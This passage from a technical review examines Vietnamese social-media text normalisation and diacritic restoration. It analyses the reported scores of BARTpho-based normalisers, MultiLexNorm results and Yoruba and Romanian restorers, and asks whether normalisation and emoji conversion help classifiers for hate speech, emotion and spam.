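Here qⱼ is the answer from rule j, p is the student's probability for each possible piece, and aⱼ and aₛ are the weights of rule j and the student. u spreads probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. Its weight, aᵤ, is the number of sources minus the sum of their weights, so it grows when the teacher gives the sources less weight. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

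Suppose, with invented numbers, that "ca" (cup) occurs in a sentence about drinking. The dictionary suggests "công an" (police), but the teacher gives it a weight of only 0.2. The student, with a weight of 0.9, assigns 90% to leaving "ca" alone and 10% to "công an". There are two sources, so aᵤ is 2 − 1.1 = 0.9 and Z is 2. "Ca" then gets (0.9 × 0.9) / 2, or 40.5%, and "công an" gets (0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) / 2, or 14.5%. The remaining 45% is spread thinly over tens of thousands of pieces, so "ca" is the teacher's most likely output, but the probabilities it passes on still reflect its uncertainty.

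**The training loop.** Each round has four steps:

1. The student labels a random sample of the uncorrected comments (1,000 for BARTpho).
2. The teacher learns its weights, first by favouring agreement between the sources and then from the hand-corrected comments.
3. The student trains on the teacher's probabilities.
4. The student trains again on the hand-corrected comments, to undo errors it has picked up.

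The team ran ten rounds and compared the result with the plain student and with ordinary self-training, in which the student learns from its own proposals without a teacher.

| Model | Training | F1 | Recall | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTpho | Student only | 82.72 | 78.94 | 99.22 |
| | Self-training | 84.79 | 82.91 | 98.97 |
| | Full framework | 84.94 | 83.32 | 99.04 |
| ViSoBERT | Student only | 73.97 | 75.52 | 98.25 |
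| | Self-training | 73.56 | 76.23 | 97.79 |
| | Full framework | 75.79 | 76.85 | 98.26 |
| PhoBERT | Student only | 70.89 | 71.60 | 97.08 |
| | Self-training | 73.71 | 75.15 | 96.99 |
| | Full framework | 75.44 | 75.98 | 97.38 |

The plain BARTpho student has an F1 of 82.72 and an integrity of 99.22. The paper's abstract reports these as the framework's scores, but the full framework has a higher F1 and a slightly lower integrity.

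With BARTpho, using the teacher raised F1 by only 0.15 points over ordinary self-training. Choosing BARTpho over ViSoBERT made a difference of about nine points. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that training took a lot of computing for the improvement it brought, and that they had not optimised their dictionary and regular expressions.

ViSoBERT lost the least accuracy when experimenters removed diacritics from classification datasets, but it is a mediocre normaliser, partly because its vocabulary is small. A classifier only has to take a rare word as input, whereas this kind of normaliser has to be able to output it. ViSoBERT's vocabulary lacks "ngỗng" (goose), so it deleted that word from a comment about a goose.

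*ViSoLex* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2025) describes a later version that also trains the model to detect which words are non-standard. This raised BARTpho's F1 from 84.94 to 85.28 and ViSoBERT's from 75.79 to 77.22. The paper gives the earlier BARTpho model's integrity as 98.88 rather than 99.04, without explaining the change. It also marks ViSoBERT's accuracy as improved, although its figures show a fall from 95.42% to 95.08%.

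### What these rates mean for one comment

A 20-word comment in which 17% of the words need changing has 3.4 wrong words on average. With a recall of 83.32%, BARTpho corrects about 2.8 of them and leaves about 0.6 wrong. With an integrity of 99.04%, it also damages about 0.2 of the 16.6 correct words, so the number of wrong words falls from 3.4 to about 0.7. If errors were independent, a little under half of such comments would be entirely correct after normalisation.

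The same normaliser would help less in cleaner text. If only one word in 50 were non-standard, it would correct about 0.33 words per comment and damage 0.19. At about one in 90, it would damage as many words as it corrected. These figures assume that recall and integrity stay the same in cleaner text, which nobody has tested for this model, but they show why a normaliser with an integrity of 99% can be harmful on carefully written text.

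A classifier does not need every word, so the 0.7 words matter only if the label depends on them. The errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Rare names, foreign words and new slang are harder to normalise than "ko", and some of them are the words that distinguish one comment from another.

### Typical failures

The framework paper gives examples of bad output but not how often each kind occurs. The uncorrected comments have no standard versions to compare the output with, so the team could only inspect samples by eye.

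In the most alarming example, an advertisement for phone credit written without diacritics, BARTpho changed numbers that needed no correction. It turned "120.000 d" (120,000 đồng) into "100 nghìn điểm" (100 thousand points) and a monthly amount of 20,000 into 10,000. It also expanded "tb", which stood for "subscribers", to "trung bình" (average).

Other errors came from abbreviations with more than one meaning. In a phone review, "nv" stood for "nhân viên" (staff), but the model expanded it to "nhân vật" (character), which changed praise for very enthusiastic staff into praise for a very enthusiastic character. The model also turned the informal "oki" (OK) into the meaningless "o kí".

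BARTpho cannot encode some emoticons, so it omits them. It dropped the ":))" from the end of a comment by a student whose family would not let them take a job. The words alone read like a complaint, but the smile suggests the student found it funny, so an emotion classifier would lose a useful clue. ViSoBERT tended to damage foreign words, and changed "founder" to "f thậter".

Some output has errors where word pieces join. "Nhiẻt", a misspelling of "nhiệt" (the first syllable of the Vietnamese word for "enthusiastic"), became "nhiệtẻt", which is the correct syllable followed by the end of the misspelled one. "Cuc kì" (extremely) became "cực kì kì", repeating the second syllable.

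The same model handled many other comments well. It turned "thuong wa di" (I feel so sorry) into "thương quá đi", both restoring the diacritics and translating the teencode. In a longer review with several abbreviations and missing diacritics, it got only the first word wrong.

### Training on stripped copies

Comments with no diacritics are rare in ViLexNorm, and the first version of the framework normalised them poorly. Nguyen and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a second copy of the training comments with 50%, 80% or 100% of the diacritics removed.

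| Diacritics removed from the added copy | BARTpho F1 | BARTpho integrity | ViSoBERT F1 | ViSoBERT integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added copy | 84.94 | 99.04 | 75.79 | 98.26 |
| 50% | 84.27 | 98.20 | 71.82 | 96.43 |
| 80% | 85.40 | 98.30 | 70.86 | 96.62 |
| 100% | 85.64 | 98.61 | 72.19 | 96.91 |

Copies without any diacritics raised BARTpho's F1 by 0.7 points but lowered its integrity score by 0.4. ViSoBERT got worse on both measures at every rate. ViSoLex later added a detection task, which recovered most of ViSoBERT's loss and brought its F1 to 75.93 with copies that had no diacritics.

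The team removed the diacritics from copies of the training and development comments but does not mention doing so for the test comments. The table therefore probably shows how the extra training affects ordinary comments, not how well the models restore text without diacritics. The paper gives only examples of such restoration, including "dang o tieu vuong quoc ma an noi kieu day ha" (you're in the emirate and you talk like that?). When trained without the stripped copies, BARTpho got three of the 11 syllables right and replaced the harmless "kieu" (manner) with "ngu" (stupid), which could have led a hate speech classifier to flag the comment. After training on fully stripped copies, it got nine right and no longer added the insult.

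### Byte-level models and MultiLexNorm

MultiLexNorm, a 2021 competition, gave researchers a common test of normalisation in 12 languages and language mixtures, all written in the Latin alphabet. David Samuel and Milan Straka of Charles University in Prague won by at least 14 points with a model based on ByT5.

ByT5 is a sequence-to-sequence model that reads and writes bytes, the units in which computers store text. A plain Latin letter is one byte, and a letter with diacritics is two or three. ByT5 needs no vocabulary of word pieces, so it can read and write any spelling. Samuel and Straka put markers around a single word in the sentence and trained ByT5 to output only that word's standard form. The model uses the whole sentence as context but cannot drop or reorder the other words, because it never rewrites them. However, it must run once for every word.

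Buaphet, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MultiLexNorm++*, added Vietnamese, Indonesian, Thai, Japanese and Korean to the test. They compared ByT5 with a lookup table that replaces each word with its most common normalised form in the training data. They retrained ByT5 without the artificial examples that Samuel and Straka had used, and this may have lowered its scores.

They also designed a system around large language models. An encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, first detects which words need changing. A lookup table then replaces those that nearly always have the same standard form. The language model receives only the remaining words, each marked in its sentence, along with eight worked examples. Sending only the detected words meant processing 95% less text, so running GPT-4o on all 17 test sets cost about $9.30.

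The table shows the ERR, in per cent, for eight of the 17 languages and the average for all of them.

| Language | Words needing change | Lookup table | ByT5 | Gemma-3-27B with lookup | GPT-4o with lookup | GPT-4o without lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 16.0% | 75.6 | 77.4 | 77.6 | 80.0 | 72.2 |
| Indonesian | 47.5% | 58.9 | 67.9 | 66.5 | 68.4 | 53.4 |
| English | 6.9% | 64.9 | 70.4 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 58.6 |
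| German | 18.0% | 32.0 | 61.6 | 53.5 | 55.0 | 64.5 |
| Turkish | 37.0% | 15.4 | 57.6 | 50.8 | 54.9 | 54.7 |
| Thai | 4.7% | 41.9 | 6.9 | 43.1 | 44.0 | 37.9 |
| Japanese | 7.0% | 5.8 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 22.5 | 20.5 |
| Korean | 7.5% | 6.4 | −2.4 | −8.7 | −8.7 | −12.2 |
| Average of 17 | 15.6% | 38.3 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 53.5 | 49.1 |

On the Vietnamese dataset ViLexNorm, where the same respellings recur constantly, the lookup table beat GPT-4o used without a table and came within five points of the best system. The BARTpho framework's published scores imply an ERR of roughly 77% to 79%, so it may be only slightly better than a table of common replacements, though the comparison is loose because the two teams aligned the words differently. In Turkish, where a word can take many endings, the table's ERR is only 15%.

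GPT-4o with a lookup table matched ByT5 on average and beat it in six of the 17 languages. The three open models, Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, had lower averages. Adding the lookup table raised scores in most languages but lowered GPT-4o's German score by more than nine points. All four language models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results do not show how well current models perform.

Detecting the non-standard words was easier than replacing them correctly. If every detected word had been replaced correctly, the average ERR would have been 85.6%. Wrong replacements made up most of the remaining errors, and over-corrections were the next most common. The language models also sometimes refused to answer or ignored the instructions, and Buaphet and colleagues suspect that informal words caused this.

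ByT5's low scores in Thai and Korean probably come from its use of bytes. A Thai word takes 9.5 bytes on average and a Vietnamese word 4.2, so ByT5 has to get a much longer sequence right for each Thai word. When the team converted Thai into Latin letters, ByT5's ERR rose from 6.9% to 35.4%. Its ERR rose less for Korean and fell slightly for Japanese, although the paper describes the conversion as helping in all three languages.

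The Korean results for the language models are doubtful, because GPT-4o's ERR of −8.7% implies an accuracy of about 91% but the paper lists 78%. Buaphet and colleagues write that wrong replacements of non-standard words lower their precision, but for nearly all the languages their scores fit a formula that penalises only changes to words that were already correct. Their Vietnamese precision of 96% for GPT-4o is therefore not comparable with the BARTpho framework's 88%.

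### Restoring diacritics

Diacritic restoration is a narrower task than lexical normalisation because the letters are already right, so a restorer can be designed to make most kinds of over-correction impossible. Náplava, Straka and Straková (2021), in *Diacritics Restoration using BERT with Analysis on Czech language*, trained a multilingual BERT model to choose an instruction for each word piece instead of writing new text. For the Czech "dite", the right instruction puts an acute accent on the i and a caron (a small v) on the e, which gives "dítě" (child). Another instruction leaves the piece unchanged. The program ignores any instruction that does not fit, such as one that puts a ring on a letter that cannot have one.

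The program takes its instructions from the training text, keeping every combination that occurs at least twice. This gives 189 instructions for Irish and 2,018 for Vietnamese. The program can put the wrong mark on a letter, but it cannot change a price or delete a word.

The table shows the number of wrong words per 1,000 on clean Wikipedia text, compared with the best earlier system, from 2018.

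| Language | 2018 system | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| French | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Polish | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Spanish | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Hungarian | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| Slovak | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Czech | 9.4 | 7.8 |
| Turkish | 7.2 | 10.5 |
| Irish | 12.9 | 11.2 |
| Romanian | 16.3 | 13.6 |
| Latvian | 25.1 | 13.7 |
| Vietnamese | 22.7 | 14.7 |

Vietnamese has the highest error rate, at 14.7 wrong words per 1,000, but that is only about 0.3 in a 20-word comment. Gorman and Pinter attribute a Vietnamese word error rate of more than 40% to the 2018 system, which is probably a mistake, since Náplava and colleagues list 2.3% for the same system.

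Some of the output counted as wrong is acceptable. Native speakers checked the Czech words on which the BERT model and the original text disagreed. In 19% of cases both versions were acceptable, as with "a game of chess" and "games of chess", which differ by one mark in Czech. In another 25% the model was right and the original was wrong. Only about 55% were real mistakes by the model.

Restoration was almost as accurate on informal Czech as on Wikipedia. The model got 99.12% of words right in web discussions and 99.18% in essays by learners, compared with 99.22% on Wikipedia. Náplava and colleagues suggest that these writers used fewer foreign words, which are difficult to restore. They did not score words that contained other spelling mistakes, so the test leaves out some of the hardest cases. They also did not run a similar test on Vietnamese comments, where teencode and abbreviations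 could make restoration harder.

Error rates are much higher in some other languages. Gorman and Pinter put the word error rate at just over 10% for Hebrew and at a similar rate for Arabic, though the Arabic figures vary widely with the test text. Writers of both languages usually omit diacritics, so there is less marked text to train on.

About 85% of Yoruba words have diacritics. In October 2026, Gali and Muhammad compared seven diacritic restorers on 3,330 sentences in *Yo-ByT5*. All seven write out the whole sentence again, so they can change letters as well as marks. The table shows four of them. The diacritic error rate is the share of marked letters that received the wrong marks, and the last column is the share of word errors in which the model changed, added or dropped a word.

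| Model | Parameters | Wrong words | Diacritic error rate | Errors that altered the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yo-ByT5 | 0.3 billion | 14.9% | 10.1% | 0.8% |
| mT5-base | 0.6 billion | 14.5% | 10.3% | 26.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 36.8% | 28.4% | 22.9% |
| ByT5-small, earlier version | 0.3 billion | 45.0% | 40.9% | 59.8% |

Yo-ByT5 and mT5-base are about equally accurate, but Yo-ByT5 almost never changes anything except the diacritics. The earlier ByT5 model has the same byte-level architecture but changed more than the diacritics in most of its errors, so the difference between the two ByT5 models must come from their training data and procedure. About 78% of Yo-ByT5's training sentences come from the Bible, so it may do worse on social media text than on this benchmark.

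The large language model, gpt-oss-120b, made nearly three times as many diacritic errors as Yo-ByT5. It also altered the underlying words more often in longer texts, preserving them in 53% of sentences shorter than 60 characters but only 3% of those with 240 or more. Gali and Muhammad tested only one such model, with one prompt. They cite a 2025 study by Toyin and colleagues in which several large language models outperformed specialised restorers on Arabic and Yoruba, though smaller ones often invented text.

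Results in Romanian varied just as widely. Nadăs and Diosan (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Diacritic Restoration in Romanian Texts*, compared language models with an "echo" program that returns the unmarked text unchanged. The echo scored 0.81 on an average of eight accuracy measures despite restoring nothing, so a high score can be misleading. GPT-4o scored 0.96, closing about four-fifths of the gap between the echo and a perfect score. Several open models did worse than leaving the text unchanged, including Llama 3 8B at 0.77 and Llama 2 7B at 0.25. These models are now old, and the comparison is weak evidence about newer ones.

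Gorman and Pinter think language models restore diacritics poorly because developers often strip the marks from pre-training text. If they are right, developers could partly fix the problem by keeping the marks, and larger models trained on stripped text would not necessarily do better.

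## Vietnamese tests with and without normalisation

Normalising Vietnamese comments before classification usually raises macro-F1, but typically by only about one point. The best-supported gains are in hate speech detection, where two older types of neural network improved by 1.9 and 2.6 points. Standardising teencode raised the scores of three pre-trained encoders by less than half a point on most tasks and lowered all three scores on spam reviews. Some of the largest reported gains depend on a few comments or come mainly from turning emoji into words.

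### The largest comparison

Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the normalisation framework's output helps classifiers. They used the datasets UIT-VSMEC, ViHSD, ViHOS, ViSpamReviews and UIT-ViSFD, which contains 11,122 smartphone reviews. For each task, they scored a classifier on the original comments and then on normalised ones.

Each dataset seems to have been normalised in full, so the second classifier was trained and tested on comments with standardised spelling. Gains in this design probably come from the classifier having fewer spellings to learn. The design does not show how adding a normaliser affects a classifier already trained on raw comments.

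Text-CNN, GRU and BiLSTM are older neural networks. Text-CNN detects informative combinations of neighbouring words, while GRU and BiLSTM process a comment word by word. PhoBERT and XLM-R are pre-trained encoders. In the smartphone reviews, an "aspect" is a feature such as the battery or the camera.

| Task | Classifier | Macro-F1 | Change in macro-F1 | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Text-CNN | 58.17 → 60.74 | +2.57 | +3.29 |
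| | GRU | 58.41 → 60.31 | +1.90 | +2.99 |
| Emotion | Text-CNN | 39.69 → 41.00 | +1.31 | +2.02 |
| | PhoBERT | 60.76 → 62.72 | +1.96 | +0.01 |
| Hateful spans | XLM-R | 48.00 → 48.13 | +0.13 | +0.02 |
| | PhoBERT | 47.21 → 47.49 | +0.28 | +0.04 |
| Spam or not | Text-CNN | 77.04 → 77.28 | +0.24 | +0.36 |
| | GRU | 73.66 → 76.21 | +2.55 | +0.79 |
| | BiLSTM | 74.56 → 75.40 | +0.84 | +0.71 |
| Type of spam | Text-CNN | 61.32 → 62.36 | +1.04 | +0.46 |
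| | GRU | 62.72 → 62.94 | +0.22 | −0.12 |
| | BiLSTM | 55.19 → 62.13 | +6.94 | +0.84 |
| Sentiment | PhoBERT | 59.67 → 59.49 | −0.18 | +0.11 |
| Aspect | PhoBERT | 59.60 → 60.74 | +1.14 | +0.05 |
| Sentiment by aspect | PhoBERT | 51.10 → 51.61 | +0.51 | +0.11 |

Macro-F1 rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons, with a median change of 1.04 points. The paper's abstract reports an average accuracy increase of 1–3%, but the average accuracy gain in its table is 0.78 points, and only three gains exceed one point. The paper also contains apparent copying errors. It prints Text-CNN's gain on type of spam as 0.04 instead of 1.04, and it lists the same two accuracies, 90.09% and 90.20%, for both sentiment and sentiment by aspect.

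The hate speech result is the strongest. Text-CNN's accuracy rose by 3.29 points on the standard test set of 6,680 comments. That is about 220 more correct labels, too many to be explained by which comments happened to be in the test set. Before normalisation, both networks were barely more accurate than labelling every comment "clean", which scores 83.1%. With normalisation, Text-CNN reached 86.85%, almost the same as the 86.88% that Luu and colleagues obtained with multilingual BERT, though Text-CNN's macro-F1 was still two points lower.

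The emotion results are less certain because the test set has only 693 comments. Text-CNN's gain of two points in accuracy is 14 comments. PhoBERT's accuracies of 63.05% and 63.06% both correspond to 437 correct labels, so the difference is due to rounding. Its macro-F1 rose because it got more comments right in some classes and fewer in others. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that normalisation helped PhoBERT with the rarer emotions. That may be true, but one Surprise comment changes macro-F1 by about 0.4 points, so five or six comments in small classes could account for most of the gain.

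The largest gain in the table, BiLSTM's rise of 6.94 points in macro-F1 on type of spam, is probably the least informative. Its accuracy rose by only 0.84 points. Macro-F1 here averages four classes, so a rise of 28 points in the F1 of a single class would be enough to produce the gain. Fake reviews make up 1.4% of ViSpamReviews, or about 56 reviews in a test set of 3,974. If BiLSTM missed nearly all of them without normalisation and found some with it, its macro-F1 would jump. The other two networks scored between 61 and 63 without normalisation, so BiLSTM's low initial score may reflect an unlucky training run more than bad spelling.

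Normalisation hardly changed the results for hateful span detection, and neither did removing diacritics. Normalisation also complicates this task because annotators marked the spans in the original text. If "kt" becomes "kinh tế", somebody has to decide which of the new words belong to the span. In the ViSoBERT paper, Nguyen and colleagues handle emojis that become several words by giving the first word the emoji's label. If that label marks the start of a span, the other words continue the span. The framework paper does not explain how its team moved the labels.

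### Single runs and shared comments

The framework paper gives one score for each condition, with no repeated runs or significance tests. A neural network trained twice on the same comments can produce different scores, because its starting values and the order of the examples are usually random. Gains of a few tenths of a point could easily come from this variation.

The ViSoBERT paper gives some idea of how much scores vary between experiments. On raw emotion comments, it reports 61.41 for PhoBERT-base and 62.55 for PhoBERT-large. The framework paper reports 60.76 for PhoBERT on raw comments and 62.72 on normalised ones, but does not say which size it used as a classifier. Its normalised score is only 0.17 points higher than PhoBERT-large reached without normalisation in the ViSoBERT experiment, which was done at the same university.

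Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the whole table. If normalisation had no effect and each comparison were an independent coin toss, 14 or more gains out of 15 would occur about once in 2,000 tries. The comparisons are not independent, since several share a dataset and all share a normaliser, but the pattern still suggests a small average benefit.

Some test comments probably also helped to train the normaliser. Its uncorrected training text came from these same five datasets, and a field in that text records whether each entry came from the training, development or test part. The effect is likely to be small. The team used the BARTpho version, which was trained on at most 10,000 of the 121,087 uncorrected entries, so most test comments played no part. The normaliser may work slightly better on these datasets than on new comments, but it had no access to the emotion, hate speech or spam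 labels and so cannot have passed them to the classifiers.

Before normalising, the team converted text to lower case, put spaces around emoji and punctuation, and replaced people's names with "@username". The paper does not make clear whether the "before" comments went through the same steps. If they did not, part of the gain may come from this preparation rather than from normalisation. For example, separating "quá=))" into "quá" and "=))" lets a word-based network recognise a common word without correcting its spelling.

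### A test set of 44 comments

The same team had tested normalisation on hate speech a year earlier, in *Automatic Textual Normalization for Hate Speech Detection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). Annotators wrote standard versions of 2,181 comments from ViHSD, and the team then trained a sequence-to-sequence normaliser. It reached an F1 of 58.3% on non-standard words, compared with about 85% for the later BARTpho version.

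They concluded that even this weak normaliser improved hate speech detection by about 2% in accuracy and 6% to 7% in macro-F1. But they used only 438 comments for the classification test, and divided them 8:1:1 into training, validation and test sets. That leaves about 350 comments for training and 44 for testing. The accuracies in the paper correspond exactly to whole numbers of comments out of 44:

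| Classifier | Comments | Correct labels | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-CNN | Original | 34 of 44 | 77.27% | 35.61% |
| | Normalised | 35 of 44 | 79.55% | 41.45% |
| GRU | Original | 33 of 44 | 75.00% | 28.57% |
| | Normalised | 34 of 44 | 77.27% | 35.61% |

Each classifier therefore got one more comment right after normalisation. The macro-F1 scores make it possible to work out what probably happened. Suppose that 33 of the 44 test comments were clean, nine belonged to one abusive class and two to the other. A classifier that labels everything "clean" has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1 for the clean class, so

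F1 for "clean" = 2 × 0.75 × 1 / (0.75 + 1) = 0.857

macro-F1 = (0.857 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 28.57%

The GRU scored exactly this on the original comments, so it had apparently learned nothing useful. If a classifier correctly labels one of the nine abusive comments and labels everything else clean, its F1 scores are 0.868, 0.2 and 0, and its macro-F1 is 35.61%. With two of the nine correct, its macro-F1 is 41.45%. All four scores in the paper fit this pattern. After normalisation, the GRU correctly labelled one abusive comment instead of none, and Text-CNN two instead of one.

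A single comment thus accounts for the apparent seven-point rise in macro-F1. With 44 test comments, the 95% margin of error for an accuracy of 77% is about 12 points either way, so the experiment can't show whether normalisation helped, harmed or did nothing. The 2024 test on the full dataset is much better evidence, and its scores changed in the same direction.

The 2023 test also favoured normalisation, because the team had discarded every comment without a non-standard word. About 18% of the tokens in its normalisation test set needed changing. The 438 comments already had standard versions written by people, so the team could have scored a classifier on those too. The difference in accuracy between the original and human-corrected versions would have shown how much was lost to non-standard spelling, and hence what share of the loss the normaliser recovered. This comparison would be especially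 informative on a larger set of comments.

### Spelling correction and emoji in a simple classifier

In *Exploiting Vietnamese Social Media Characteristics for Textual Emotion Recognition in Vietnamese*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2020) describe a much-cited method for cleaning Vietnamese comments. They used multinomial logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each word a weight for each emotion and adds up the weights. Cleaning the comments raised the classifier's F1 on the UIT-VSMEC test set from 55.57% to 62.95%. These appear to be weighted F1 scores, so they are not comparable with the macro-F1 scores above.

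The 7.4-point gain came from cleaning that had several parts, so it may not all be due to normalisation. Nguyen and Nguyen added the parts one at a time on the validation set, so we can see which ones mattered. They represented comments either by plain word counts or by TF-IDF, which gives less weight to words that occur in many comments. Each row of the table keeps the changes in the rows above it.

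| Change to the comments | F1, word counts | F1, TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.07 | 53.39 |
| Shorten repeated characters | 54.85 | 53.60 |
| Replace emoji and emoticons with English names | 55.55 | 55.16 |
| Translate the names into Vietnamese | 58.17 | 57.29 |
| Correct misspellings and abbreviations from a dictionary | 58.07 | 57.99 |

Handling emoji and emoticons added 3.3 points with word counts and 3.7 with TF-IDF. The spelling dictionary, which had 736 entries such as "bjo" for "bây giờ" (now), had no consistent effect. It lowered one score by 0.10 and raised the other by 0.70. In a variant that kept only one copy of each repeated emoji, the dictionary raised the word-count score by 0.38 and lowered the TF-IDF score by 0.40.

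Emoji made such a difference because the classifier had been ignoring most of them. Nguyen and Nguyen explain that the software treats an emoji as a one-letter word and an emoticon as punctuation, and usually filters out both. Replacing them with names kept them in the input. Translating the names helped further, probably because a crying face and the word "khóc" (cry) then had the same form, so the classifier could combine evidence from both. These steps change how the text represents emotion, so their benefit is weak evidence about whether correcting "ko" to "không" helps.

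Shortening repeated characters lowered the word-count score by 1.22 points and raised the TF-IDF score by 0.21. The step turned "luônnn" into "luôn" (always), but it also turned ":))))" into ":)", which may have removed useful information about how strongly the writer felt. It shortened "quáaaaa" to "quáa" instead of "quá" (very), because the rule only removed exact repeats and á and a are different characters.

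The final test probably overstates the benefit as well. Nguyen and Nguyen adjusted the classifier's settings to suit the cleaned comments and then used the same settings for the raw ones. A classifier tuned for raw comments might have scored higher than 55.57% on them. Their best result, 64.40%, also reflects two steps that don't correct spelling: removing certain common words and selecting the most important clause. Selecting the clause changed only 23 of the 693 test comments.

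Emoji can also cause classification errors. The classifier labelled "nghe ngọt thế :((" (sounds so sweet) as Sadness because of the frowning emoticon, although the correct label was Enjoyment.

### Teencode and emoji in pre-trained encoders

In the ViSoBERT paper, Nguyen and colleagues repeated this kind of test with three much stronger classifiers. They standardised teencode and misspellings using rules that build on those of Nguyen and Nguyen, so that "ăng kơmmmmm" became "ăn cơm" (eat rice). The table shows how macro-F1 changed after this step, calculated from the paper's scores, with the large versions of PhoBERT and TwHIN-BERT.

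| Encoder | Emotion | Hate speech | Sentiment | Spam reviews | Hateful spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhoBERT | +0.16 | +0.27 | +0.39 | −0.76 | +0.03 |
| TwHIN-BERT | +0.16 | +0.45 | +0.11 | −0.93 | +0.02 |
| ViSoBERT | +0.06 | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.29 | +0.13 |

Every score rose slightly except those on spam reviews, which all fell. ViSoBERT's accuracy on emotion rose from 68.10% to 68.25%, a difference of one comment out of 693. On hate speech it rose by 0.02 points, or about one comment out of 6,680. Nguyen and colleagues describe the improvement as relatively insignificant and unstable, given the effort it takes to write the rules.

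The losses on spam reviews involve more comments. TwHIN-BERT's accuracy fell by 0.98 points, or about 39 reviews out of 3,974, and PhoBERT's by 0.65, or about 26. ViSoBERT lost only about six. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the losses to removing the repeated letters that pad some reviews. They did not test this explanation by keeping the repeated letters while standardising everything else.

The framework paper found the opposite on the same dataset, where normalisation raised macro-F1 for all three older networks. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because both the classifiers and the normalisers differed. A subword tokeniser splits "shopppppp" into pieces, and an encoder can learn that strings of repeated letters often indicate spam. A network with a fixed list of whole words may have no entry for "shopppppp", so shortening it loses less information. The 2023 rules were designed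 to remove repetition, while the neural normaliser sometimes leaves an unusual spelling alone. Nobody has run both normalisers with both kinds of classifier on these reviews, so it is unclear which difference matters more.

The same paper tested the effect of converting emoji into Vietnamese text and of removing them. The table again shows changes in macro-F1.

| Encoder | Emoji | Emotion | Hate speech | Sentiment | Spam reviews | Hateful spans |
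|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhoBERT | Converted | +0.80 | +0.18 | +0.26 | +0.14 | +0.16 |
| | Removed | +0.26 | −0.29 | +0.26 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| TwHIN-BERT | Converted | +0.21 | −1.71 | −0.88 | +0.04 | +0.19 |
| | Removed | −1.87 | −1.01 | −1.72 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| ViSoBERT | Converted | −0.46 | −1.52 | −0.90 | −0.81 | +0.21 |
| | Removed | −1.33 | −1.79 | −1.77 | −1.11 | −0.08 |

Some of the changes printed in the paper differ from these. For example, it marks PhoBERT's sentiment score as falling after conversion, although the reported scores rise.

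PhoBERT gained from emoji conversion on all five tasks. Its tokeniser does not distinguish one emoji from another, so conversion gives the encoder information it would not otherwise get. On the emotion task, the gain was 0.80 points, five times the gain from standardising teencode.

ViSoBERT and TwHIN-BERT learned from social media text that contained emoji, and converting emoji to words mostly made them worse. One likely reason is that conversion makes a crying face at the end of a comment look like the word "khóc" ("cry") in a story about a child, which means something different. Removing emoji usually did more harm than converting them, because it deletes the signal completely.

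Whether conversion helps therefore depends on what the encoder has already learned. The same preparation raised PhoBERT's hate speech score and lowered ViSoBERT's by 1.5 points. Developers who apply a cleaning procedure from an older paper to a newer encoder may reduce its accuracy.

### A dictionary against a neural normaliser

*ViGoEmotions* (Tran, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared a hand-made dictionary with ViSoLex, the later version of the framework's neural normaliser. Its dataset contains 20,664 comments, each with one or more of 28 labels (27 emotions plus "neutral"). About a third are relabelled comments from UIT-VSMEC.

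They prepared the comments in three ways. The first used the dictionary and kept emoji, the second used the dictionary and converted emoji into Vietnamese words, and the third used ViSoLex and kept emoji. The table shows macro-F1 on the development set for eight pre-trained models.

| Model | Dictionary, emoji kept | Dictionary, emoji converted | ViSoLex, emoji kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 50.36 | 53.08 | 49.98 |
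| XLM-R | 56.71 | 56.22 | 56.01 |
| PhoBERT | 57.03 | 60.08 | 56.00 |
| viBERT | 49.91 | 53.34 | 49.75 |
| BARTpho | 49.96 | 53.22 | 49.66 |
| ViT5 | 55.96 | 58.57 | 55.17 |
| ViSoBERT | 62.33 | 62.01 | 61.18 |
| CafeBERT | 61.45 | 60.73 | 59.89 |

ViSoLex scored lower than the dictionary with all eight models, by 0.16 to 1.56 points and by 0.76 on average. Each difference is small and comes from a single run, but the direction is consistent. Tran and colleagues suggest that ViSoLex did worse because nobody had adapted it to their comments. They also used the version based on ViSoBERT, which normalises much less accurately than the BARTpho version. The result is therefore evidence against this normaliser more than against neural normalisers in general.

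The experiment cannot show whether normalisation is useful, because none of the three conditions used raw comments. Before applying the dictionary or ViSoLex, the team had already shortened repeated letters, turning "cườiiiiii" into "cười" (laugh). A fourth condition with untouched comments would have shown whether the dictionary helped or just did less damage.

Converting emoji raised the scores of five models by 2.6 to 3.4 points and lowered those of XLM-R and the two strongest models, ViSoBERT and CafeBERT, by 0.3 to 0.7. These figures contradict a passage in the paper that describes keeping emoji as better for most models. They agree with the ViSoBERT paper, where conversion also helped PhoBERT and slightly harmed ViSoBERT on emotion classification. PhoBERT gained 3.05 points here and 0.80 there, perhaps because the exact emoji matters more for distinguishing 27 emotions than six.

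Converting emoji to their names also cut ViSoBERT's lead over PhoBERT from 5.3 points to 1.9. Much of ViSoBERT's advantage on these comments therefore seems to come from its ability to use emoji, and a simple list of emoji names gave PhoBERT a large part of the same benefit.

### Restored diacritics, language models and dialect

The studies above normalised several kinds of non-standard word at once, but Le-Hong worked on missing diacritics alone. Le-Hong reports that two neural restorers, based on the phonetic structure of Vietnamese syllables, improved the accuracy of hate speech detection on Vietnamese social networks. This fits the stripping experiments, in which missing diacritics lowered hate speech scores by several points. The practical benefit must depend on how many comments lack diacritics.

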